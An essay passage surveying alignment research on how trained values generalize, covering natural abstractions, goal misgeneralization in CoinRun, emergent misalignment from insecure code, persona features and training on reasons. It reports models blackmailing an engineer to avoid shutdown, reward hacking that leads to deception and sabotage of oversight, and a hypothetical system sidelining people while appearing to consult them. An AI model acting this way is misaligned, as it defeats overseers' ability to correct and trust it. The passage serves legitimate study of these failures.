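Christiano had made a broader version of the argument in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, under the heading "You get what you measure". Training can only reward results that people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes. People want less crime, but a system that discouraged victims from reporting crimes could score just as well. In the rater example, people want the truth, but training rewards the raters' approval.

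### Values as a concept the network already has

John Wentworth's 2020 essay *Alignment By Default* gives the most hopeful account of how a network could learn the values behind a rater's judgments. In the essay's first example, a complete simulation of a forest's molecules would contain every tree without marking any of them as a tree. Yet networks trained on images often have a single neuron or direction that responds to trees. Wentworth explains this by proposing that "tree" is a *natural abstraction*, a summary of everything about an object that matters to things far away from it. The exact position of each molecule has no predictable effect at a distance, so a network with limited capacity does better to keep the summary.

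Wentworth argues that "human" is a natural abstraction too, and that people have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. He put the chance that networks trained for prediction end up with a simple internal representation of human values at about 70%. He later narrowed the claim to the things people value, and said he was agnostic on whether values themselves are natural abstractions. The narrower claim is considerably less useful here, because a network could have excellent concepts of friends, pain and forests without a concept of how people weigh them against each other.

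If the representation exists, later training on ratings could teach the network to use it, since using its model of human values would earn good scores even though the ratings reflect those values imperfectly. In the rater example, this is the stage before 4,600 answers. Wentworth says that the data must be good enough to point to human values but too noisy for the network to learn how people collected it, and that it may be impossible to meet both conditions. He estimated a 10–20% chance of success if the representation is simple. He most expected failure to come from developers adjusting their methods until a system looked right to them, so that their judgments would cause the same problem as the rater's.

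Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use a similar trade-off to explain why training might go wrong. They consider an idealized learner that weighs all possible settings of a network's weights by how well they fit n examples. Suppose that one solution is simple but slightly inaccurate, and another is accurate but complex. The logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple one is approximately

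Δλ · log n − Δℓ · n,

where Δℓ is its extra error per example and Δλ is the extra complexity of the accurate solution. Complexity here depends on how precisely the weights must be set. If small changes in many directions leave the error almost the same, the solution counts as simple. With Δℓ = 0.01 and Δλ = 5, the learner prefers the simple solution until it has seen about 4,200 examples.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply this to a developer who writes thousands of pages of flawless instructions, so that only one way of behaving fits them perfectly. If the data are limited, learning could still favor a crude rule that complies in most cases. They also warn that some patterns are true but dangerous to learn. For example, a very capable system might learn that people make worse decisions than it does, and gradually sideline them while appearing to consult them. The formula describes ideal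 statistical learning, and ordinary training may behave differently, although small transformers have moved from simple solutions to accurate ones as the formula describes.

Wentworth hopes that the simple solution will be human values, while Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues fear that it will be a shortcut. The formula is compatible with both. Which solution is simpler depends on the concepts that earlier training has built, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that developers can't predict which it will be until they understand how data shapes a network's internal structure. They acknowledge the objections that trial and error may be enough, as it has been for building capable models, and that such an understanding may be out of reach.

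### Skills and aims on unfamiliar ground

In this debate, a system's *capabilities* are its skills, and its *alignment* is how well its aims match what people want. The two sides disagree about which will generalize better to situations unlike training.

*Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), by Beren Millidge, argues that alignment will probably extend to new situations better than capabilities do, because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, and small children know what they want long before they can get it. A reward model is often a small addition to a large language model, which suggests that the large model has already learned most of what the reward model needs. People write about values constantly, so a network learns them from ordinary text with almost no extra training. A cautious system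 can also treat any outcome it is unsure about as bad, whereas uncertainty about how to achieve something is much harder to handle.

These are good reasons to expect a capable network to judge most situations as people would, but they are weaker where judging is hard. Confirming that a large program has no security flaws can be harder than writing it, and the 50 wrong labels all came from answers the rater could not check. Millidge also warns that a system trained hard against a reward model may find outputs that the reward model scores too highly.

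Soares takes the opposite view in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), developing a point Eliezer Yudkowsky made earlier that year in *AGI Ruin*. He argues that many tasks teach the same lessons about accurate reasoning and effective planning, because the same logic and physical laws apply everywhere. Training therefore pushes systems towards general competence from many directions. But general competence can serve almost any goal, and no comparable force pushes a system towards the goals its developers intended. His main example is evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes and gave them hunger and sexual desire, which served that end at the time. When people later understood reproduction, they invented contraception, which let them satisfy sexual desire without passing on their genes.

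One reply to Soares is that AI training resembles evolution in some ways but not others, and any successful method will exploit a difference between them. Soares himself notes that developers, unlike evolution, can foresee problems and adjust the training.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, written at Goodfire AI in 2026, explains the mechanism most clearly. Suppose flawed training data has taught a model that logarithms usually begin with the digit 2. When the model later designs a bridge, its simulation gives absurd results, and the model can trace the error and correct it. Now suppose that raters slightly preferred flattery, and the model has learned to value both kindness and making people dependent on it. The model may notice its desire to make people dependent, but no calculation fails because of it. Whether the model tries to remove that desire depends on its other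 desires, which came from the same training.

A model could instead want to have whatever values its trainers intended, which would give it a reason to correct itself. The essay argues that this wish is itself a value, and training would have to instil it cleanly enough to override the model's other values. It also argues that good values can lose out during training, because a sincere model would sometimes tell raters what they did not want to hear and so would score lower than a model that always pleased them.

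In his review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes writes that the two sides partly assume different amounts of autonomy. This difference explains much of their disagreement. When people supervise a system closely and can see its mistakes, their feedback can correct its aims, much as the failure of a bridge it designed can correct its arithmetic. A system that works alone for long periods still gets corrections from the world but few from people. Byrnes ends up mostly pessimistic.

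### Knowing a value and acting on it

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once we separate knowing human values from acting on them. A generous novelist can write a convincing miser. Similarly, a model has to represent the values of both honest people and swindlers to predict what they write, but this ability doesn't determine how the model will behave when it acts for itself. Millidge's arguments mostly concern knowledge, and he says he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in an agent. Soares expects capable systems to know human values well, and the Goodfire essay says that misunderstanding what supervisors want is not the main obstacle.

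For the same reason, Soares gives little weight to models' good answers to moral questions. Training can teach a model to say that poisoning an opponent is wrong the same way it teaches the capital of France. Good answers do rule out the simplest failure, in which a system causes harm because it doesn't know people would object, but they don't show what the system will do when a harmful action would serve its goal.

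The orbit experiments raised the question of whether a network uses a force that a probe can read from it. Researchers could test a value in the same way. If a probe can read from a model's activity whether an answer is honest, they could edit that representation and see whether the model's choice changes. But a model that chooses answers only by expected approval would also respond to the edit, since raters usually approve of honesty. To distinguish this model from one that values honesty, researchers would need to use cases where a dishonest answer wins approval and edit the representations of honesty and expected approval separately. Even then, the result would cover only the situations they tested.

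### Where the comparison with physics breaks down

Training on values differs from training on orbits in important ways, but in both cases several processes can fit the same examples, and inductive bias helps determine which one the network learns.

Gabriel (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that a system could aim at a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values, and that these differ significantly. Suppose someone who has resolved to give up gambling asks for a link to a betting site. The instruction is to provide the link, but the person's ideal preferences probably favour refusing. With an orbit, the right answer doesn't depend on who asks, and Kepler's and Newton's solutions give the same positions for a single planet, so predictions can succeed without settling which is the true process. Gabriel's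 targets conflict even on ordinary requests, so developers have to choose one before they can say whether a network has generalized correctly.

A network's predictions also don't affect the planet it predicts, but in reinforcement learning the model's own answers become its next training data, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues emphasize. If the rater approves false answers that it can't check, the model will tend to write more of them. The rater could then wrongly approve 100 of the next 1,000 answers instead of 50, which would strengthen the case for modelling the rater.

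Testing is also harder for values. Researchers can double the mass of a simulated star and see whether a network's predictions hold up. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Joe Carlsmith sees the central difficulty as the lack of a safe way to run the corresponding test on a powerful AI system, since the test would give the system a real chance to do serious harm. Less powerful systems are easier to check, and Evan Hubinger writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that people could still understand what models at the time were doing by reviewing their work directly. A model's reasons for behaving well matter most when people can no longer review its work this way.

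It is also unclear how closely a system has to match human values to be safe. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith compares the problem to image classifiers, which can be reliable enough even though they make mistakes no person would make. He thinks a powerful system might likewise behave safely because of a complicated mix of motives very unlike ours. Such a system would match human values only in its outputs, much as the formula n(n+1)/2 gives the sum of the numbers from 1 to n without adding them one by one. But we can prove that the formula is right for every n, and we have no such proof for the behaviour of a powerful AI system.

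## Experiments on how trained values generalize

Without a proof, researchers have to rely on experiments. They train a network on one kind of behaviour, change the situation and see which tendencies carry over. An unintended result can have at least three explanations. The network may have recovered the source of its data, such as the aims of whoever wrote it. It may have shifted towards a character it had already learned from ordinary text, such as a film villain. Or it may have learned a trait that accompanied the intended one in training.

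These explanations make different predictions. If a network has recovered the source, changing the source should change its behaviour on new inputs to match. If it has shifted towards a known character, it should also show that character's other traits, whether or not the source had them. If it learned a trait through a correlation, that trait should fade when the training data breaks the correlation.

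### Running past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, and in training it always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent's skills carry over to the new situation but it pursues something other than what earned the reward.

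An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come only from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. How often an agent gets the coin is therefore a poor measure of whether it pursues the coin, unless the rate is compared with such a baseline.

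This is another case of underspecification, because "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level. Breaking the correlation by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents miss it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. In a maze game, however, agents that had learned to look for cheese in the top right corner kept relying on location even when the cheese was only sometimes there. This continued until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large.

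Agents in two other games learned different kinds of substitute goal. One agent, trained to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, much as the video models kept a ball's colour and changed its shape. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys and trained with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

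These results support the view that the agents learned a trait correlated with the intended goal. They learned from the games, not from text full of characters, and more varied levels weakened the wrong goal. Which trait they learned is less certain, because "go right" and "go to the wall" also coincide in CoinRun. Further tests by Langosco and colleagues favoured "go right" for the part of the network that chooses actions, but the part that estimates future reward had learned a different substitute for the goal, based on location.

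### Insecure code

Language models learn about many kinds of people before developers train them to be assistants, so a small change in training can draw on knowledge that the new examples don't contain. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model gave hostile and harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model. It did not arise from training on secure code or on insecure code that the training data presented as educational.

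The answers in the educational control were also insecure, so flawed code alone can't explain the hostility. The network may be inferring what kind of author would write such answers, much as the small transformers inferred a hidden state from a sequence of symbols.

Suppose 99% of authors are ordinary helpers and 1% are malicious. When asked for working code, helpers leave a security flaw in 5% of answers and malicious authors in 50%. Each flawed answer from an author then multiplies the odds that the author is malicious by 10. Two flawed answers raise those odds from 1:99 to about even, and six raise them to about 10,000:1. If a teacher asks for flawed code to show a class, both kinds of author provide it, so the odds don't change.

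Even if this reading is right, the network hasn't recovered the literal source of the data, which came from language models used by researchers, not from a malicious programmer. For later datasets of bad advice, researchers instructed GPT-4o to write answers whose harm was subtle, plausible and narrow, but the models trained on them became broadly harmful. The network may have recovered the author who would most likely have written such answers in ordinary text. Researchers could test this by rewriting the requests so that the same flaws look like the work of a careless beginner. A network that infers the author should then become careless on other subjects, rather than hostile.

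### Characters inside the model

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended the result beyond code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any of the areas led to broad misalignment, and training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained only on bad car maintenance advice gave suggestions such as robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

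The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning when a grader rewarded inaccurate answers. This training provided only scores and no author's text, which is evidence against the idea that the model simply copies a malicious author. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes mentioned an identity other than ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy persona".

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into many directions, or features, of which only a few are active at once. They trained it on activity from GPT-4o's original training text, then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. Out of 2.1 million features, they chose 1,000 candidates and tested each by adding it to the model's activity. The feature with the strongest effect, which they call the toxic persona, was active in ordinary text on quotations from morally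 questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed such answers. Several of the other strong features were related to sarcasm.

OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), looked at features that became less active after fine-tuning. The feature whose activity fell most was strongly active at the start of the assistant's turn. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models without making them incoherent. In the original model, turning down many of the protective features did little harm. Fine-tuning on bad advice therefore seems to both strengthen bad characters and weaken the default assistant.

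These interventions are the best evidence that a shift among characters learned earlier causes the effect. This explanation also fits how easily the effect reverses. In a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, about 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But no single character accounts for all the results. Models trained on insecure code talked more about control and violated privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. None of these patterns matched the effect of any one feature.

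### Why training prefers the broad solution

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues tried to train a model to give bad medical advice but otherwise stay the same. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. When they mixed in good advice on other subjects, so that one example in six was bad, the model still became broadly misaligned. When they added enough good advice to prevent this, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

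They succeeded by adding a penalty for any change in the model's answers on other subjects. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. The network can therefore represent a narrow solution.

The researchers then compared the two solutions. The broad one reached a lower loss on the medical training data with a smaller change to the weights, and random noise damaged it less. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model became broadly misaligned. These results connect emergent misalignment to the inductive bias in modular addition, where a preference for small weights favoured the general method over memorization, though here the general method is undesirable.

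Surprisingly, being broadly harmful improves a model's predictions of bad *medical* advice. One of the researchers suggests that a narrow model needs an internal check for whether a question is medical, and that occasional failures of this check greatly increase the loss. Suppose the broad model gives every bad answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit each. The narrow model gives 0.6 when its check works, but 0.001 in the 5% of cases where the check fails. Its average loss is 0.95 × 0.74 + 0.05 × 9.97 ≈ 1.2 bits, which is worse than the broad model's, although it usually predicts better. A reader objected that language models are very good at recognizing medical questions, so the check should rarely fail. The researchers had not yet measured how often it fails.

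These results explain why training reaches the broad solution, but not why "be harmful in general" is so easy to learn. A later version, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), adds that the direction for general misalignment has more influence than the narrow one on the model's predictions of ordinary training text. This supports the idea that the model had already learned the concept in earlier training. The paper also reports that experts surveyed in advance failed to predict emergent misalignment, so people's sense of which rule is simpler was a poor guide to which rule is easier for the network to learn.

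### Distance from the training data

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the character reading. Li and colleagues measured how far 822 questions that can plausibly be answered in a harmful way lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal activity. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, the fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to questions closer to the data. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The relation is real but probably weaker for individual questions than −0.73 suggests, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and chose the layer where the correlation was strongest.

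The form of the data also mattered. Rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. An inference about the author's malice should depend mainly on the content, so this result is some evidence against the view that the model generalizes only by inferring what kind of author wrote the data.

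Li and colleagues also found that models misaligned by different datasets don't always share an internal direction. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical-advice direction from the model trained on medical advice lowered its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. There may therefore be no single "evil" direction that every such dataset activates.

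The paper concludes that emergent misalignment is not a switch to an evil persona, because models instructed to be evil showed no consistent relation between distance and harmfulness. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the instructed models' average correlation of −0.08 combines strong correlations in opposite directions, from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another.

A network can also adopt a character only in some situations. *Persona corruption and role miscasting* distinguishes two ways this could produce misalignment. The chance of a harmful answer is roughly the chance that the prompt brings out a role times the chance that the role answers harmfully, summed over all the roles the model can play. Suppose the assistant appears 99% of the time and answers harmfully in 0.1% of cases, while a villain appears 1% of the time and answers harmfully in 80%. The total is about 0.9%.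 Fine-tuning could raise it to 24% by making the villain appear in 30% of cases, or by corrupting the assistant so that it answers harmfully almost a quarter of the time.

If the villain appears mainly on questions that resemble the training data, the model will become less harmful as questions become less similar to that data, as Li and colleagues found. Their result therefore rules out a complete change of character but not a partial one. Researchers could test whether fine-tuning brings out the villain or corrupts the assistant by using the model's internal activity to identify which role is active before it answers. If harmful answers also occur when the assistant role is fully active, fine-tuning has corrupted the assistant.

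### How much of the effect is real

In all these experiments, a language model judges which answers are misaligned. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs, and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small model on harmless but unusual data. After training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder music, 5.88% of its coherent answers were misaligned. After training on crude toilet themes, 4.52% were. A liking for out-of-tune recorder music doesn't suggest a malicious author, so part of the effect may come from pushing a model away from its usual training, which weakens its good behaviour along with much else. An effect of a few per cent should therefore be compared with the effect of fine-tuning on harmless but unusual data.

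Surface features can also distort the results. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but this effect depended largely on a difference in response length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the model misaligned and then aligned again. Response length is a simple example of a correlated trait, and Wang and colleagues' quick realignment should be checked for the same problem.

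A single misalignment score also doesn't show which behaviours have generalized. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. The character reading predicts that certain traits should appear together, so testing it requires measuring them separately. A villain character is a good explanation if a dataset brings out cruelty, lying and a wish for power in the proportions found in fictional villains, but a narrower trait is a better one if only one of these appears.

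### Old birds and test cheating

Generalization can be just as broad when the training data is true and harmless. In late 2025, researchers at Truthful AI fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on American bird names that were standard in 1838 but have since fallen out of use. The model began to answer questions on other subjects as though it were living in the 19th century. The Center for AI Safety's *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation* describes the experiment as a case where training for a specific goal has unpredictable effects elsewhere.

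The bird-name result is the best candidate here for recovering a source, since the names do come from that period and the period explains all of them. But a vaguely old-fashioned character would explain them too. Training separate models on bird names from 1750, 1838 and 1900 would help distinguish these explanations. If the models have recovered the period, their answers about inventions and politics should change with the date of the names, whereas a stock old-fashioned character would give much the same answers each time.

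A more realistic danger is reward hacking, which means exploiting gaps in a reward, as the code that recognized its three tests did. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that emergent misalignment can follow when a model learns to reward hack during reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues found a narrower effect in models that learned to cheat on real coding problems. The models then deceived people, made up facts and sabotaged oversight more often, but scored 0% on the main test of broad misalignment. The toxic persona feature still became more active in one of these models.

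A network that had recovered the grading program would cheat wherever it expected the same grading, but would have no reason to become hostile in conversation. Deception and sabotage partly fit this explanation, because both can help a model hide its cheating. The increase in the toxic persona feature suggests that a change in character also contributes. Experimenters could subtract the feature and see which behaviours remain. If the model still deceives people, but only when it expects a score, it has probably learned about the grader.

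### Changing what the examples imply

If the meaning of an example depends on its request, developers can change what a model learns by changing only the requests. In *inoculation prompting*, they add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as insecure code, and remove it after training. The flawed answer then shows only that its author followed the instruction, as in the educational control. Tan and colleagues, who named the method, found that it can prevent emergent misalignment and can make a model learn only one of two traits that occur together in its training data. Azarbal and colleagues used it in reinforcement learning to reduce reward hacking.

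Anthropic reports some limits of the method. Prompts that bring out a behaviour more strongly tend to inoculate against it better, but the relation is noisy, so developers can't reliably pick the best prompt in advance. Longer training also weakened the effect in some cases.

An inference about the code's author would explain why inoculation works, but there is a simpler explanation. If the instruction already makes the model likely to write insecure code, the flawed examples produce little loss, so training changes the weights little. This would happen even if the network inferred nothing about the author. Researchers could test the two explanations by comparing prompts that make the flawed code equally likely but give different motives for it, such as teaching a lesson on security and planning to rob a customer. Only the author explanation predicts that models trained with these prompts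 will differ on other subjects.

### Teaching the reasons

The same kind of generalization might also spread good values. In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes acted very badly in invented dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used these dilemmas to compare ways of training Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the average rate of bad behaviour across tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

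| Added training data | Tokens | Bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusing in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusing, with more ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without its final rewrite | about 3 million | 19% |

The examples in the second row all showed the assistant resisting a temptation very similar to those in the tests, but training on them barely helped. Examples in which the assistant also discussed its values worked much better. The advice data is more impressive because it is far less similar to the tests. Its examples show a user facing the dilemma and the model only giving advice, whereas in the tests the model itself acts, by sending emails or using other tools. A model trained on the advice also did better in a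 broader assessment of misbehaviour than those trained on the dilemmas.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than demonstrations alone. The table supports this but doesn't quite isolate the effect of reasons. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit its *constitution*, a detailed account of the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for it (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026, *Claude's Constitution*). This can change the advice as well as the reasons. A cleaner test would hold the advice fixed and compare good reasons, irrelevant reasons of the same length and no reasons.

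They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. The most effective combination lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not involve blackmail or similar tests. In experiments on a smaller model, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Several results from Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models shift between characters. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in a dilemma had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good behaviour was partly tied to the character "Claude". Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training left gaps, the model fell back on what it had learned about AI systems from science fiction. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

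Some of the good behaviour also depended on the format. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of Anthropic's training against harmful behaviour used conversations without tools. When the researchers added descriptions of tools that the model never needed and made the background instructions more varied, behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster. Models may have learned to behave well in chats partly because good behaviour had earned rewards there, much as the CoinRun agents learned to go right.

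This is the closest case to recovering a known source of values, because much of the training data comes from one written document, the constitution. Models with better recall of the document also blackmailed less. But they were trained on different amounts of text, and more training could have improved both recall and behavior without one causing the other. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests cover a limited set of situations, and they don't expect these methods to stop reward hacking when the training rewards it.

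OpenAI has a similar aim but has not published comparable results. In October 2026 it reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI said that its models do not yet fully reflect the new version and that it was exploring training methods to help them internalize the principles.

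In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the spec's new examples have answers too obvious to teach what to do in difficult cases. A training example has the same problem if honesty, kindness and obedience all lead to the same answer, because it can't show a model which to follow when they conflict.

Researchers could write two constitutions that both forbid blackmail and sabotage but rest on different principles. One would give more weight to people's own choices, the other to their welfare. The researchers would train one copy of a model for each constitution, using only examples where both documents recommend the same action and matching the examples in format and length. Then they would test both models on cases that neither document mentions, such as a patient who refuses a treatment that would save her life. If each model follows its own document's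 principle, it has recovered something about the process that generated its training data. If both act like the same kindly AI from fiction, training has mainly selected a familiar character. If their answers change when the same case is presented as a task with tools instead of a conversation, at least part of what they learned is tied to the format.
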